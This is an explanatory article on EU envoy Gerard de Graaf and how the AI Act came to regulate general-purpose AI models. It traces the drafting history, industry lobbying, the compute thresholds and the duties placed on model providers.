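# Gerard de Graaf on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

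## 2021 to early 2023: the AI Act before ChatGPT and the EU's new envoy in San Francisco

Gerard de Graaf is a Dutch official of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which proposes laws and enforces some of them. Since 1 September 2022 he has been the EU's Senior Envoy for Digital to the United States and head of its San Francisco office. Part of his job is to explain European technology law to American companies and lawmakers. That now includes the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024.

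The Commission's first version of the AI Act, published in April 2021, dealt with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The final law also puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, regardless of how customers use the models. De Graaf took up his post sixteen months after the first version was published and three months before ChatGPT was released.

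### De Graaf's career and the San Francisco office

De Graaf joined the Commission in 1991 and was a trade counsellor at its delegation in Washington from 1997 to 2001. He later moved to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, where his responsibilities included telecommunications, copyright, cybersecurity and technical standards. In his last post before San Francisco, he was the director responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms moderate content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts how the largest platforms, the "gatekeepers", may use their market power. He also co-chaired two working groups, one on green technology and one on data and platforms, in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides.

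These details come from his official biography, *Gerard de Graaf*, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic corps. The biography does not mention the AI Act, and de Graaf did not claim any part in drafting it in interviews from his first months in California. He was one of the officials responsible for the platform laws, but he spoke about the AI Act as a well-placed colleague of the people who had written it.

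AI was not yet de Graaf's main subject. In September 2022, the regulatory news service MLex interviewed him for *EU's Silicon Valley envoy seeks to build new relationship with Big Tech*, and the conversation was nearly all about the DSA and DMA. The article mentioned AI as a technology his office would follow and noted in brackets that EU legislation on it was under way. De Graaf said he had heard that some 17 American states had introduced laws relating to AI and that four or five had passed. He saw a risk of fragmentation, and compared California's role within the United States to the EU's in the world.

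The office opened in rooms at the Irish Consulate, under the authority of the EU's delegation in Washington, and by late September its staff had grown from two to four. The EEAS says the office explains EU policy to people on the West Coast and reports to Brussels on technology and American policy debates. De Graaf called it "the eyes and ears of the EU on the ground" in *From Westphalia to San Francisco*, an early 2023 interview with EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy. He said Californians tend to look towards the Pacific, and if nobody explains what the EU is doing, they fill the gap with "caricatures, myths and misunderstandings". His example was the idea that Europe regulates technology because it cannot compete in it.

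The office does not enforce EU law. De Graaf told EU Cyber Direct that DG CONNECT enforces the DSA, and that DG CONNECT and the Commission's competition department enforce the DMA. His own office would support them, but it was "not a sheriff outpost". He had also told MLex, "We are not here to write fines." The same division later applied under the AI Act, with the Commission's AI Office supervising model developers.

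The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gave the office the task of promoting EU standards, regulations and "governance models" when it announced the opening in *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy* (2022). The office is therefore not a neutral source of information, and de Graaf's job when he speaks publicly about the AI Act is to put the EU's case.

### The proposal of April 2021

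The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, after publishing a White Paper on AI in February 2020 and holding a public consultation that drew 1,215 responses. The *Explanatory Memorandum* that introduces the draft law sets out the options the Commission weighed, which ranged from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. The Commission chose binding requirements for high-risk systems only, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, and argued that this would keep costs down and target the rules where harm was likely.

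So the duties followed the use of a system. In the press release of the same day, the European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), the Commission sorted uses into four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The proposal banned these uses outright. One example is "social scoring" by governments, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour and treats them better or worse accordingly.
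- **High risk.** These uses were legal under strict conditions. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is one.
- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty was openness. People talking to a chatbot should know that it is a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The proposal left these alone. Spam filters belong here, and so, in the Commission's view, did the vast majority of AI systems.

Most of the text concerned the high-risk level. Before selling such a system, its provider (the company or person that develops it and puts it on the market) had to assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show that the system was accurate and secure. The provider then had to put the system through a conformity assessment, the kind of check that medical devices and lifts already went through. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

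Whether a system counted as high risk depended on its "intended purpose", an idea the Commission took from product safety law. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system was high risk if its intended purpose was on the list in an annex to the law, or if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products.

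### A text model with no intended purpose

That works well for software built to do one job but badly for a model that can do many. Suppose a company trains a large text model and sells access to it without specifying a use. One customer builds a chatbot for a shop, and another builds a tool that ranks job applicants.

Under the 2021 proposal, the chatbot is a limited-risk system, and shoppers must know they are dealing with a machine. The ranking tool is high risk because recruitment is on the proposal's list of high-risk uses. The customer who sells the tool under its own name is the provider and must meet all the high-risk requirements. The company that trained the model did not specify a listed purpose for it, so none of those requirements apply to that company, even though its choice of training data affects how both products behave.

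Article 10 of the proposal required the data used to train a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The recruitment firm would have had difficulty meeting this requirement, because the model's developer held most of the data and nothing in the high-risk rules obliged the developer to share it. Similarly, under Article 28, a customer who changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it took over the original provider's responsibility and became the provider.

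If the developer ran its own chatbot or sold its own recruitment tool, it would have to follow the rules for those products like any other company. But it had no duties for the model itself when selling it for others to build on.

There was a case for drawing the line there, because the danger of a text model depends a great deal on its use, and a firm that ranks job applicants knows more about hiring than the firm that trained the model. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, made the opposite case before ChatGPT, in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022. It took up an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, that if developers have no duties, the whole burden of compliance falls on their customers. Many of those customers are small European firms, which might find the task too heavy or even technically impossible. The institute added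 that a single flaw in a widely used model can appear in hundreds of products. It also thought developers were best placed to foresee misuse, though it conceded that they would not foresee all of it. OpenAI itself had been surprised when GPT-3, the text model it released in June 2020, learned to write simple computer programs.

The point about missing information is hard to rebut because it follows from who holds the data. The claim that firms might be unable to comply was more speculative in 2022, when none had yet had to try.

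GPT-3 was already ten months old when the Commission left such models out of its draft law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, attribute the omission to path dependence. The White Paper of February 2020 had taken shape during a debate about single-purpose statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Policymakers had learned from scandals over these tools to look for harm in biased data and in sensitive settings. The Commission carried the White Paper's approach into the draft, and the newer models did not fit it.

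### How the draft could change

A Commission proposal is only the first draft of an EU law. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each work out their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then negotiate a single text in closed talks known as trilogues, and Parliament and Council must both adopt it. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state without first being written into national law.

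The Council moved first on general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which chaired its meetings in the second half of 2021, put an article on "general purpose AI systems" into the Council's first compromise text. By May 2022, several governments had commented on it and committees in Parliament had offered their own ideas. Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers realised the size of the gap after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Slovenian article suggests that at least some of them had seen the gap a year earlier, and that ChatGPT made it more urgent.

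A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that can serve as the base for many different applications. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) contrasts this with older machine learning, where each new task required a new labelled dataset and a new model. Developers train a foundation model once, at great expense, and then adapt it.

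The final law instead uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Article 3(63) defines it as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The definition depends on what the model can do, not on its intended purpose, which was central to the 2021 draft. The law also distinguishes the model from a general-purpose AI *system*, which is a product built on such a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

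### The "carbon copy" claim

The AI Act was still unfinished when de Graaf spoke to EU Cyber Direct in early 2023. Asked how EU digital law compared with American policy, he singled out AI and said the US AI Bill of Rights "is a carbon copy" of the AI Act. The only difference, he said, was that the American text was voluntary while the European one would become binding.

The American text was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published on 4 October 2022. De Graaf was right that it was voluntary. The office itself described it as a non-binding white paper that did "not constitute U.S. government policy".

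He also had a point about the content. The Blueprint has five principles: systems should be safe and effective; they should not discriminate; they should protect people's data; people should get notice and an explanation when a system affects them; and a human should be available when it fails. Four of these fairly closely resemble the 2021 proposal's duties for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, checks for bias in data, transparency and human oversight. The exception is data privacy, which the EU deals with mainly in a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Reveals Long-Anticipated 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2022), the principles apply to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. The scope therefore overlaps too, since this would include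 systems used in hiring and credit, which are both on the EU's high-risk list.

Beyond that, the two have less in common. The Blueprint has no banned uses, conformity assessments, public register of high-risk systems or fines, which make up much of the AI Act. Making it binding would not have closed the gap, because it was designed around separate policies for sectors such as health, labour and education, which existing agencies would carry out. *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, an April 2023 comparison from the think tank Brookings, found common ground in the risk-based approach and the broad principles, but "more differences than similarities" in the specifics. It added that no American agency in any sector had the legal powers to enforce all of the principles.

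Under the EU proposal, the provider of the tool that ranks job applicants would have had to complete a conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could apply existing discrimination law to an employer that used the tool, and could require some transparency. The American Blueprint was more generous to the applicant in one respect, because its principles were for the person affected by a system, who should get an explanation. In the 2021 proposal, the "user" to whom a provider owed information was the organisation running the system, in this case the employer.

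"Copy" also implies that the Americans took their text from Brussels. That is possible, since the EU proposal came eighteen months earlier, but shared sources would explain the overlap just as well. The European Commission wrote in 2021 that its requirements were largely consistent with other international recommendations and principles. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint, presents it in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* as part of an American habit of relying on existing law and voluntary cooperation from industry.

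De Graaf made the remark while arguing that the two sides agreed on objectives, and he went on to say that they differed over how to regulate. The remark holds up reasonably well as a claim about aims, but the phrase "the only difference" does not. He liked this kind of comparison. A few months earlier he had told MLex that a White House statement of principles on tech platforms "could have come out of Brussels quite easily", and that some wording in bills before Congress had been "cut and pasted" from the EU's platform laws. Such comparisons were useful to an envoy whose task was to win Americans over to European rules, because they made it seem that Americans were already writing the same ones.

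The 2021 proposal and the Blueprint also both dealt with automated systems at the point where they affect people, and neither set separate rules for the developers of general-purpose models. De Graaf did not mention this similarity.

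## 2023: how foundation models came into the Act, and how de Graaf described the debate

In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency added an article on general-purpose AI to the Council's draft. The article explicitly excluded such systems, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024). France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, instead drafted a separate title for general-purpose systems. It would have required providers to meet some of the high-risk requirements if their systems were used in high-risk settings.

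The member states adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. They kept the French idea, but their views on it were diverging, so they left the details to an implementing act, rules that the Commission would write later. The position also let a company that sold a text model avoid the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. A customer who then built a recruitment tool on the model would be the one breaking those terms.

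OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

Parliament was slower than the Council, so it had time to react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high risk, which would have included ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all", as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* recounts.

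Parliament dropped that idea and wrote duties for the models' developers instead. Under the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, the developer of any foundation model had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democratic institutions and the rule of law. The developer also had to involve independent experts and document any remaining risks. Developers of generative models had to meet further requirements to disclose that content was machine-generated, design the model not to generate illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

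None of this depended on what a customer did with the model, which was the main change from the 2021 proposal. Tudorache told Fleming-Jones, in an interview for *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that the reason for the change was that such models had become a significant factor only after the Commission published its draft.

The duties would have required most developers to change their habits. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a Stanford University study that found developers "rarely disclose adequate information" about their data, computing power and deployment. But digital rights campaigners thought Parliament had retreated too far from its earlier plans.

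### De Graaf's interview of August 2023

CNBC published an interview with de Graaf on 25 August 2023, while the trilogue was under way. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms that day, and most of the article, which survives in a repost as Newsio's *Meet the guy responsible for helping Meta, Google and Amazon* (2023), is about that law. The article also discusses generative AI, which had become almost the only topic at technology events in San Francisco. De Graaf thought generative AI had brought the EU "a bit more respect and understanding".

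De Graaf found it ironic that companies, which he did not name, had criticised the EU for years for regulating too aggressively and were now asking, "Why is it taking you so long?"

He also described how the problem had changed. Six months earlier, he said, "our big concern was to legislate the handful of companies" with the resources to dominate the market. The reporter, not de Graaf, then explains that powerful language models were becoming free to use, so regulators could no longer think only about a few large firms. This explanation does not distinguish free chatbots, which a single company still controls, from models that anyone can download and modify, which may have thousands of users whom the developer cannot supervise.

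De Graaf offered no solution. He had been meeting researchers at Stanford and other universities to learn how outsiders could examine language models and what data the companies could give lawmakers. When asked about publicly funded alternatives to the big American companies' models, he said policymakers everywhere were asking such questions and had no "crystal ball".

His "handful" is a better description of policymakers' worries than of their drafts. Neither the Council's text of December 2022 nor Parliament's of June 2023 applied only to a few large companies. The idea of singling out the most powerful developers entered the trilogue only that autumn.

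### What the companies asked for

De Graaf's remark about impatient companies is plausible, but a company can want a law soon without wanting a strict one. Two months before his interview, Perrigo (2023) reported in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI was publicly calling for stronger guardrails while working to weaken the European ones.

The main evidence was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. The company argued in it that "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but granted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. According to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*, OpenAI wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that set out to serve such uses. But Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* says the company also encouraged the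 separate category of foundation models, which carried fewer duties than the high-risk label. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, obtained papers that other companies sent to governments during the trilogue:

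- **Google** wrote in early September that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". In October it asked negotiators to reject the proposed tier for advanced models. It compared that approach to inspecting how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.
- **Microsoft** welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and exempt models not placed on the market. By 13 October it was arguing for duties on the most capable models alone.
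- **Meta** sent a 134-page table with the three institutions' texts side by side. In the column where negotiators would have entered the agreed wording, it put its own.

All three also opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

These documents are stronger evidence than the group's figures on meetings, which show who had access but not who changed anyone's mind. The group counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. European firms lobbied too. About 150 signed an open letter warning of disproportionate compliance costs. One of its initiators was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral AI, a Paris start-up building its own models.

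In the CNBC article, de Graaf described only technology leaders' public calls for regulation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, was blunter at a Berkeley conference that the EU co-hosted while the Act was under negotiation. According to Open Source Initiative's *Things I learned at Brussels to the Bay*, she said that technology leaders ask for regulation in public and "sing another song" when they go to Sacramento.

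### The tiers of October and the breakdown of 10 November

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and sought a compromise through a system of tiers. Some rules would apply to all foundation models. "Very capable" models, with abilities beyond the state of the art that "may not yet be fully understood", would face more, including regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the top tier, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. That estimate was close to de Graaf's handful of companies.

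On the eve of the trilogue of 24 October, Tudorache said of the foundation-model rules, "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears." He thought the open question was how to define the models. The institutions largely agreed on the tiers the next day, and Spain circulated a draft on 5 November, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*.

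Meanwhile, France had been working against the plan. At a meeting of economy ministers in Rome on 30 October, it persuaded Germany and Italy to support self-regulation for model developers, according to sources who spoke to Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune. The split came into the open on 10 November (Tech Policy Press gives the 9th), when Parliament's team walked out of a meeting early because of opposition within the Council. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, said that as they left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

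On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany set out their case in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a two-page "non-paper", or informal position document. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and rejected a two-tier approach.

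They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in place of legal duties. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's size, intended use, limits, known biases and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment.

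The non-paper doesn't explain why the governments opposed tiers. According to the Reuters story in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), they feared that customers would trust the smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the big American ones. This is hard to reconcile with the other argument from France and Germany, that regulation would hurt Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. Both companies had criticised the tiers, although a top tier for the most capable models might well have spared them the heaviest duties.

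Opponents attacked the idea of a mandatory code without penalties. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), the researcher Jascha Bareis repeated critics' objection to the 2021 proposal, that the burden would fall on the developers' customers. Model cards would have met only part of this objection, since they would inform customers without relieving them of liability. Bareis went too far in claiming that there would be no external check or sanctioning mechanism, because the non-paper tentatively allowed for both. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the file, also criticised self-regulation, so de Graaf's own institution, the Commission, disagreed with the three governments. A parliamentary official called their paper "a declaration of war" in Euractiv (2023).

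De Graaf made no known public comment on the trilogue from September 2023 to January 2024. His next known statement on the Act is a set of slides for a California Assembly hearing on 27 February 2024, in which de Graaf (2024) summed up one of the Act's aims as "Govern the use of AI, not the technology as such". The wording is very close to the non-paper's, but this does not show that he sided with the three governments, because the phrase was widely used. Microsoft had used much the same one with the Commission in March 2023.

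### The deal of 8 December

Technical talks on 27 November brought no progress on foundation models. Spain made another proposal the next day. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker told journalists at a Science Media Center (2023) briefing on 7 December that this proposal was probably the basis of the compromise. The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended late on 8 December with binding duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models and further duties for those whose models pose systemic risk.

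Parliament won the main point, since the duties are in the law and apply to the model whatever its use, but they are considerably narrower than it had proposed. Its draft required every foundation-model developer to assess and reduce risks, while the deal keeps that requirement only for the top tier. The deal also drops the obligation to involve independent experts, as Microsoft had wanted. But Google failed to stop the top tier, and Microsoft failed to free the less capable models from all duties. The deal also keeps the required summary of training content.

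France, Germany and Italy lost on binding rules and on tiers, but some of the deal resembles what they had asked for. Providers can use a code of practice to show compliance, and the documentation they must keep covers much of what would have gone on a model card. The law also gave providers a year under the new duties before the Commission could enforce them, although that period ends on a fixed date whether or not self-regulation has been shown to fail.

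It is hard to tell how much of this came from the non-paper, because existing EU law was another possible source. Kutterer compares the two tiers to the Digital Services Act, which has general duties for all platforms and heavier ones for the largest. A provider's right to contest its classification resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act. De Graaf had been responsible for both laws in Brussels.

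### De Graaf's forecast

In August, de Graaf said the EU would "hopefully have an agreement on the text by the end of this year". The EU reached a political agreement in December with three weeks to spare, but lawyers and officials were still finishing the text in January. Tudorache, who took part in the negotiations, had predicted in October that a deal could come in mid-November.

De Graaf expected a transition of "two years or a year and a half" to follow. Whether he was right depends on the starting point and the part of the law. The dates below come from the Act as adopted in 2024; the institutions were negotiating changes to it in 2026.

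| Step | Date | Months after the deal | Months after entry into force (1 August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of new general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 20 | 12 |
| Most of the Act applies, and the Commission can enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | 32 | 24 |
| Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | 44 | 36 |

Transition periods in EU law normally run from entry into force. Counted that way, his upper figure is exactly right for the Act as a whole, which is what he was asked about, but the model duties applied six months sooner than his lower figure. Counted from the deal, the model duties fall within his range and the general date is eight months beyond it. A model developer that planned on two years from a December deal would have been ready before the general date of August 2026, but four months late for the duties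 on new models.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the model rules

Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, disputes the common account that ChatGPT took the Act's negotiators by surprise and forced them to improvise. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), he writes that his institute and others pointed out the gap in the public consultation of August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He then traces it through the Slovenian, French and Czech presidencies.

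Uuk is defending rules that he helped to shape, but other evidence supports the early date. The institute published its case in May 2022, and OpenAI would have had little reason to lobby on general-purpose systems that September if nobody had been planning to regulate them. He reads the Slovenian text as a first hint of separate treatment, which is generous because the text excluded general-purpose AI.

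Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the Act's main drafter, blamed "alarmism and time pressure" for the quality of the law in a 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council finished its position. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute then called for a six-month pause in AI development, and with the terms of Parliament and the Commission ending in 2024, everyone wanted a law quickly. Mazzini thinks lawmakers should have dealt with general-purpose models in a separate, more careful process.

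Uuk is writing about when the problem was noticed and Mazzini about how lawmakers solved it, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Uuk also says that ChatGPT made the gap "politically impossible to ignore". The drafts support both accounts. Before ChatGPT, the Council's plan depended on high-risk uses, postponed the details and let developers opt out. Duties on the models themselves, whatever their use, appeared only in 2023. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have said something about general-purpose AI, but little in the record of 2022 suggests that it would have gone as far.

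## Early 2024: the duties of model developers, and de Graaf's testimony in Sacramento

On 27 February 2024, de Graaf testified before the privacy committee of the California State Assembly. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December, but Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted it. Assembly members had introduced more than 30 AI bills that year, and the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wanted to fit them into a single framework and learn from the European law.

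De Graaf told the committee that the EU regulates particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. This fairly summarized the Commission's 2021 proposal. It fits less well with the chapter on general-purpose models from the December deal, because those rules bind a developer regardless of what its customers do with the model.

### Which models the law covers

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model depends on "significant generality" and contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one two weeks before the duties began to apply. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. FLOP are the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs, and their total is the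 training compute.

The figure is based on a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) count as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that training such a model typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

There are exceptions. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it does one job, but they do cover a smaller model with an unusually wide range of abilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

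The duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Offering the model for download or selling access to it over the internet both count as placing it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, meaning it trains the model further, becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it only has to document its own changes. A firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on a purchased model will therefore rarely have a model developer's duties, though it still has the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

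### What every provider must do

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
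- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The second duty deals with a weakness of the 2021 draft, under which the recruitment firm had to answer for data that only the model's developer had seen. The firm now receives a description of the data's type and origin and of how the developer selected it, but not the data itself. Regulators can learn more than the firm can. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, notes that the AI Office can ask about the model's design, training and estimated energy use, which the developer need not disclose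 to customers.

Open-source developers are partly exempt. They don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream developers, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, and must publish its weights (the learned parameters), its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

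### The line at 10^25

The law's heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

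The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A developer can estimate that compute before training the model, when it cannot yet measure the model's capabilities.

For large language models, a common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

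where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. A second developer uses the same number of tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters:

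6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold. Both models are far above 10^23, so both are general-purpose. If both are released by their developers as free open-source software, the developer of the smaller model needs only a copyright policy and a training summary, while the developer of the larger one has every duty in the chapter. The count is cumulative, so the smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train it.

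Developers are supposed to make this estimate before the main training run. They can base it on the model's design, as above, or on the hardware they will use, according to *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Once a developer knows that a model will pass 10^25, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. One reason for early notice, given in a recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, is that compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source model is released.

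The developer can argue in the notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones, despite the compute used to train it. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of top-tier models. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists criteria that include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. So the 70-billion-parameter model could still end up in the top tier, although its developer could later ask for a reassessment.

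Article 55 gives providers in that tier four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** They must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation.** They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level.
- **Incident reporting.** They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
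- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act does not list the tests or the risks, and a code of practice later filled in much of the detail.

### What de Graaf told the committee

When he introduced himself in Sacramento, de Graaf said he had worked in Brussels on the platform laws "and also on the AI Act". He did not describe his work on the Act.

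*Understanding AI* (2024), the agenda of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lists him on a panel about how to define artificial intelligence in Californian law, so most of his testimony was about the term "AI system". He recommended the updated definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which the EU had largely adopted. The definition centres on inference. It covers a program that judges from a photograph whether a patient has melanoma, but not a spellchecker that looks words up in a dictionary. He also noted that some Californian bills covered only objectives set by humans, and thought the definition should include objectives that a system develops for itself.

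De Graaf gave an overview of the Act before turning to the definition. His slides show the four risk levels from the 2021 proposal and no tier for models, and his spoken overview followed the same outline, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He said that "only high-risk use cases face strict rules" and, without giving a source, that the EU effectively regulated only 10% or 15% of AI. "We also do not regulate the technology as such," he added. His examples of uses that needed rules were healthcare, social security benefits and law enforcement. He compared the Act to the safety rules for lawnmowers and dishwashers.

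The model rules came up only during questions. Buffy Wicks, an Assembly member from the Bay Area, asked how industry had reacted to the Act. De Graaf said ChatGPT had come out during the negotiations, and the EU had to consider whether its existing framework could cover generative AI. "It was decided we needed a specific chapter," he said. He said the Act would regulate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the EU was setting up an office "to supervise these very powerful, generative AI models". He said recruiting experts for the office would be "a huge challenge" because governments could not pay what companies paid.

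The committee learned little about the model rules from de Graaf, though he did not conceal them. He never mentioned systemic risk, the compute threshold or what developers would have to do, and nobody asked. His slides gave no indication that the EU had rules for models at all.

His timetable was also optimistic. He expected the Act to be adopted in mid-April and to start applying by early May, but it entered into force on 1 August, and the model duties began to apply a year later.

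### Regulating uses and regulating models

The principle on de Graaf's slide, "Govern the use of AI, not the technology as such", describes only part of the Act. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has the same duties whether its customers use it to write recipes or to rank job applicants.

The principle can still reasonably be defended if "as such" is read as a real qualification. The Act leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, so it regulates products rather than a field of science. It also covers any sufficiently general model, whatever technique it uses. Most importantly, some of the rules on models exist to make the rules on uses work. The recruitment firm, for example, cannot meet its own duties without information from the developer.

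That argument explains the duty to inform downstream developers very well. It explains the copyright policy less well, because that policy concerns how the developer gathered its data, and it largely fails to explain the duties on systemic risk. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models, so use is only one of three sources. Whether a developer has this duty usually depends on how much computing it used to train the model, which is a fact about the technology.

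The comparison with lawnmowers has the same problem. An inspector knows that a lawnmower is for cutting grass and can test whether it does so safely, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against. De Graaf said that the national authorities that check household appliances would enforce the Act and would have to learn about AI quickly. However, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

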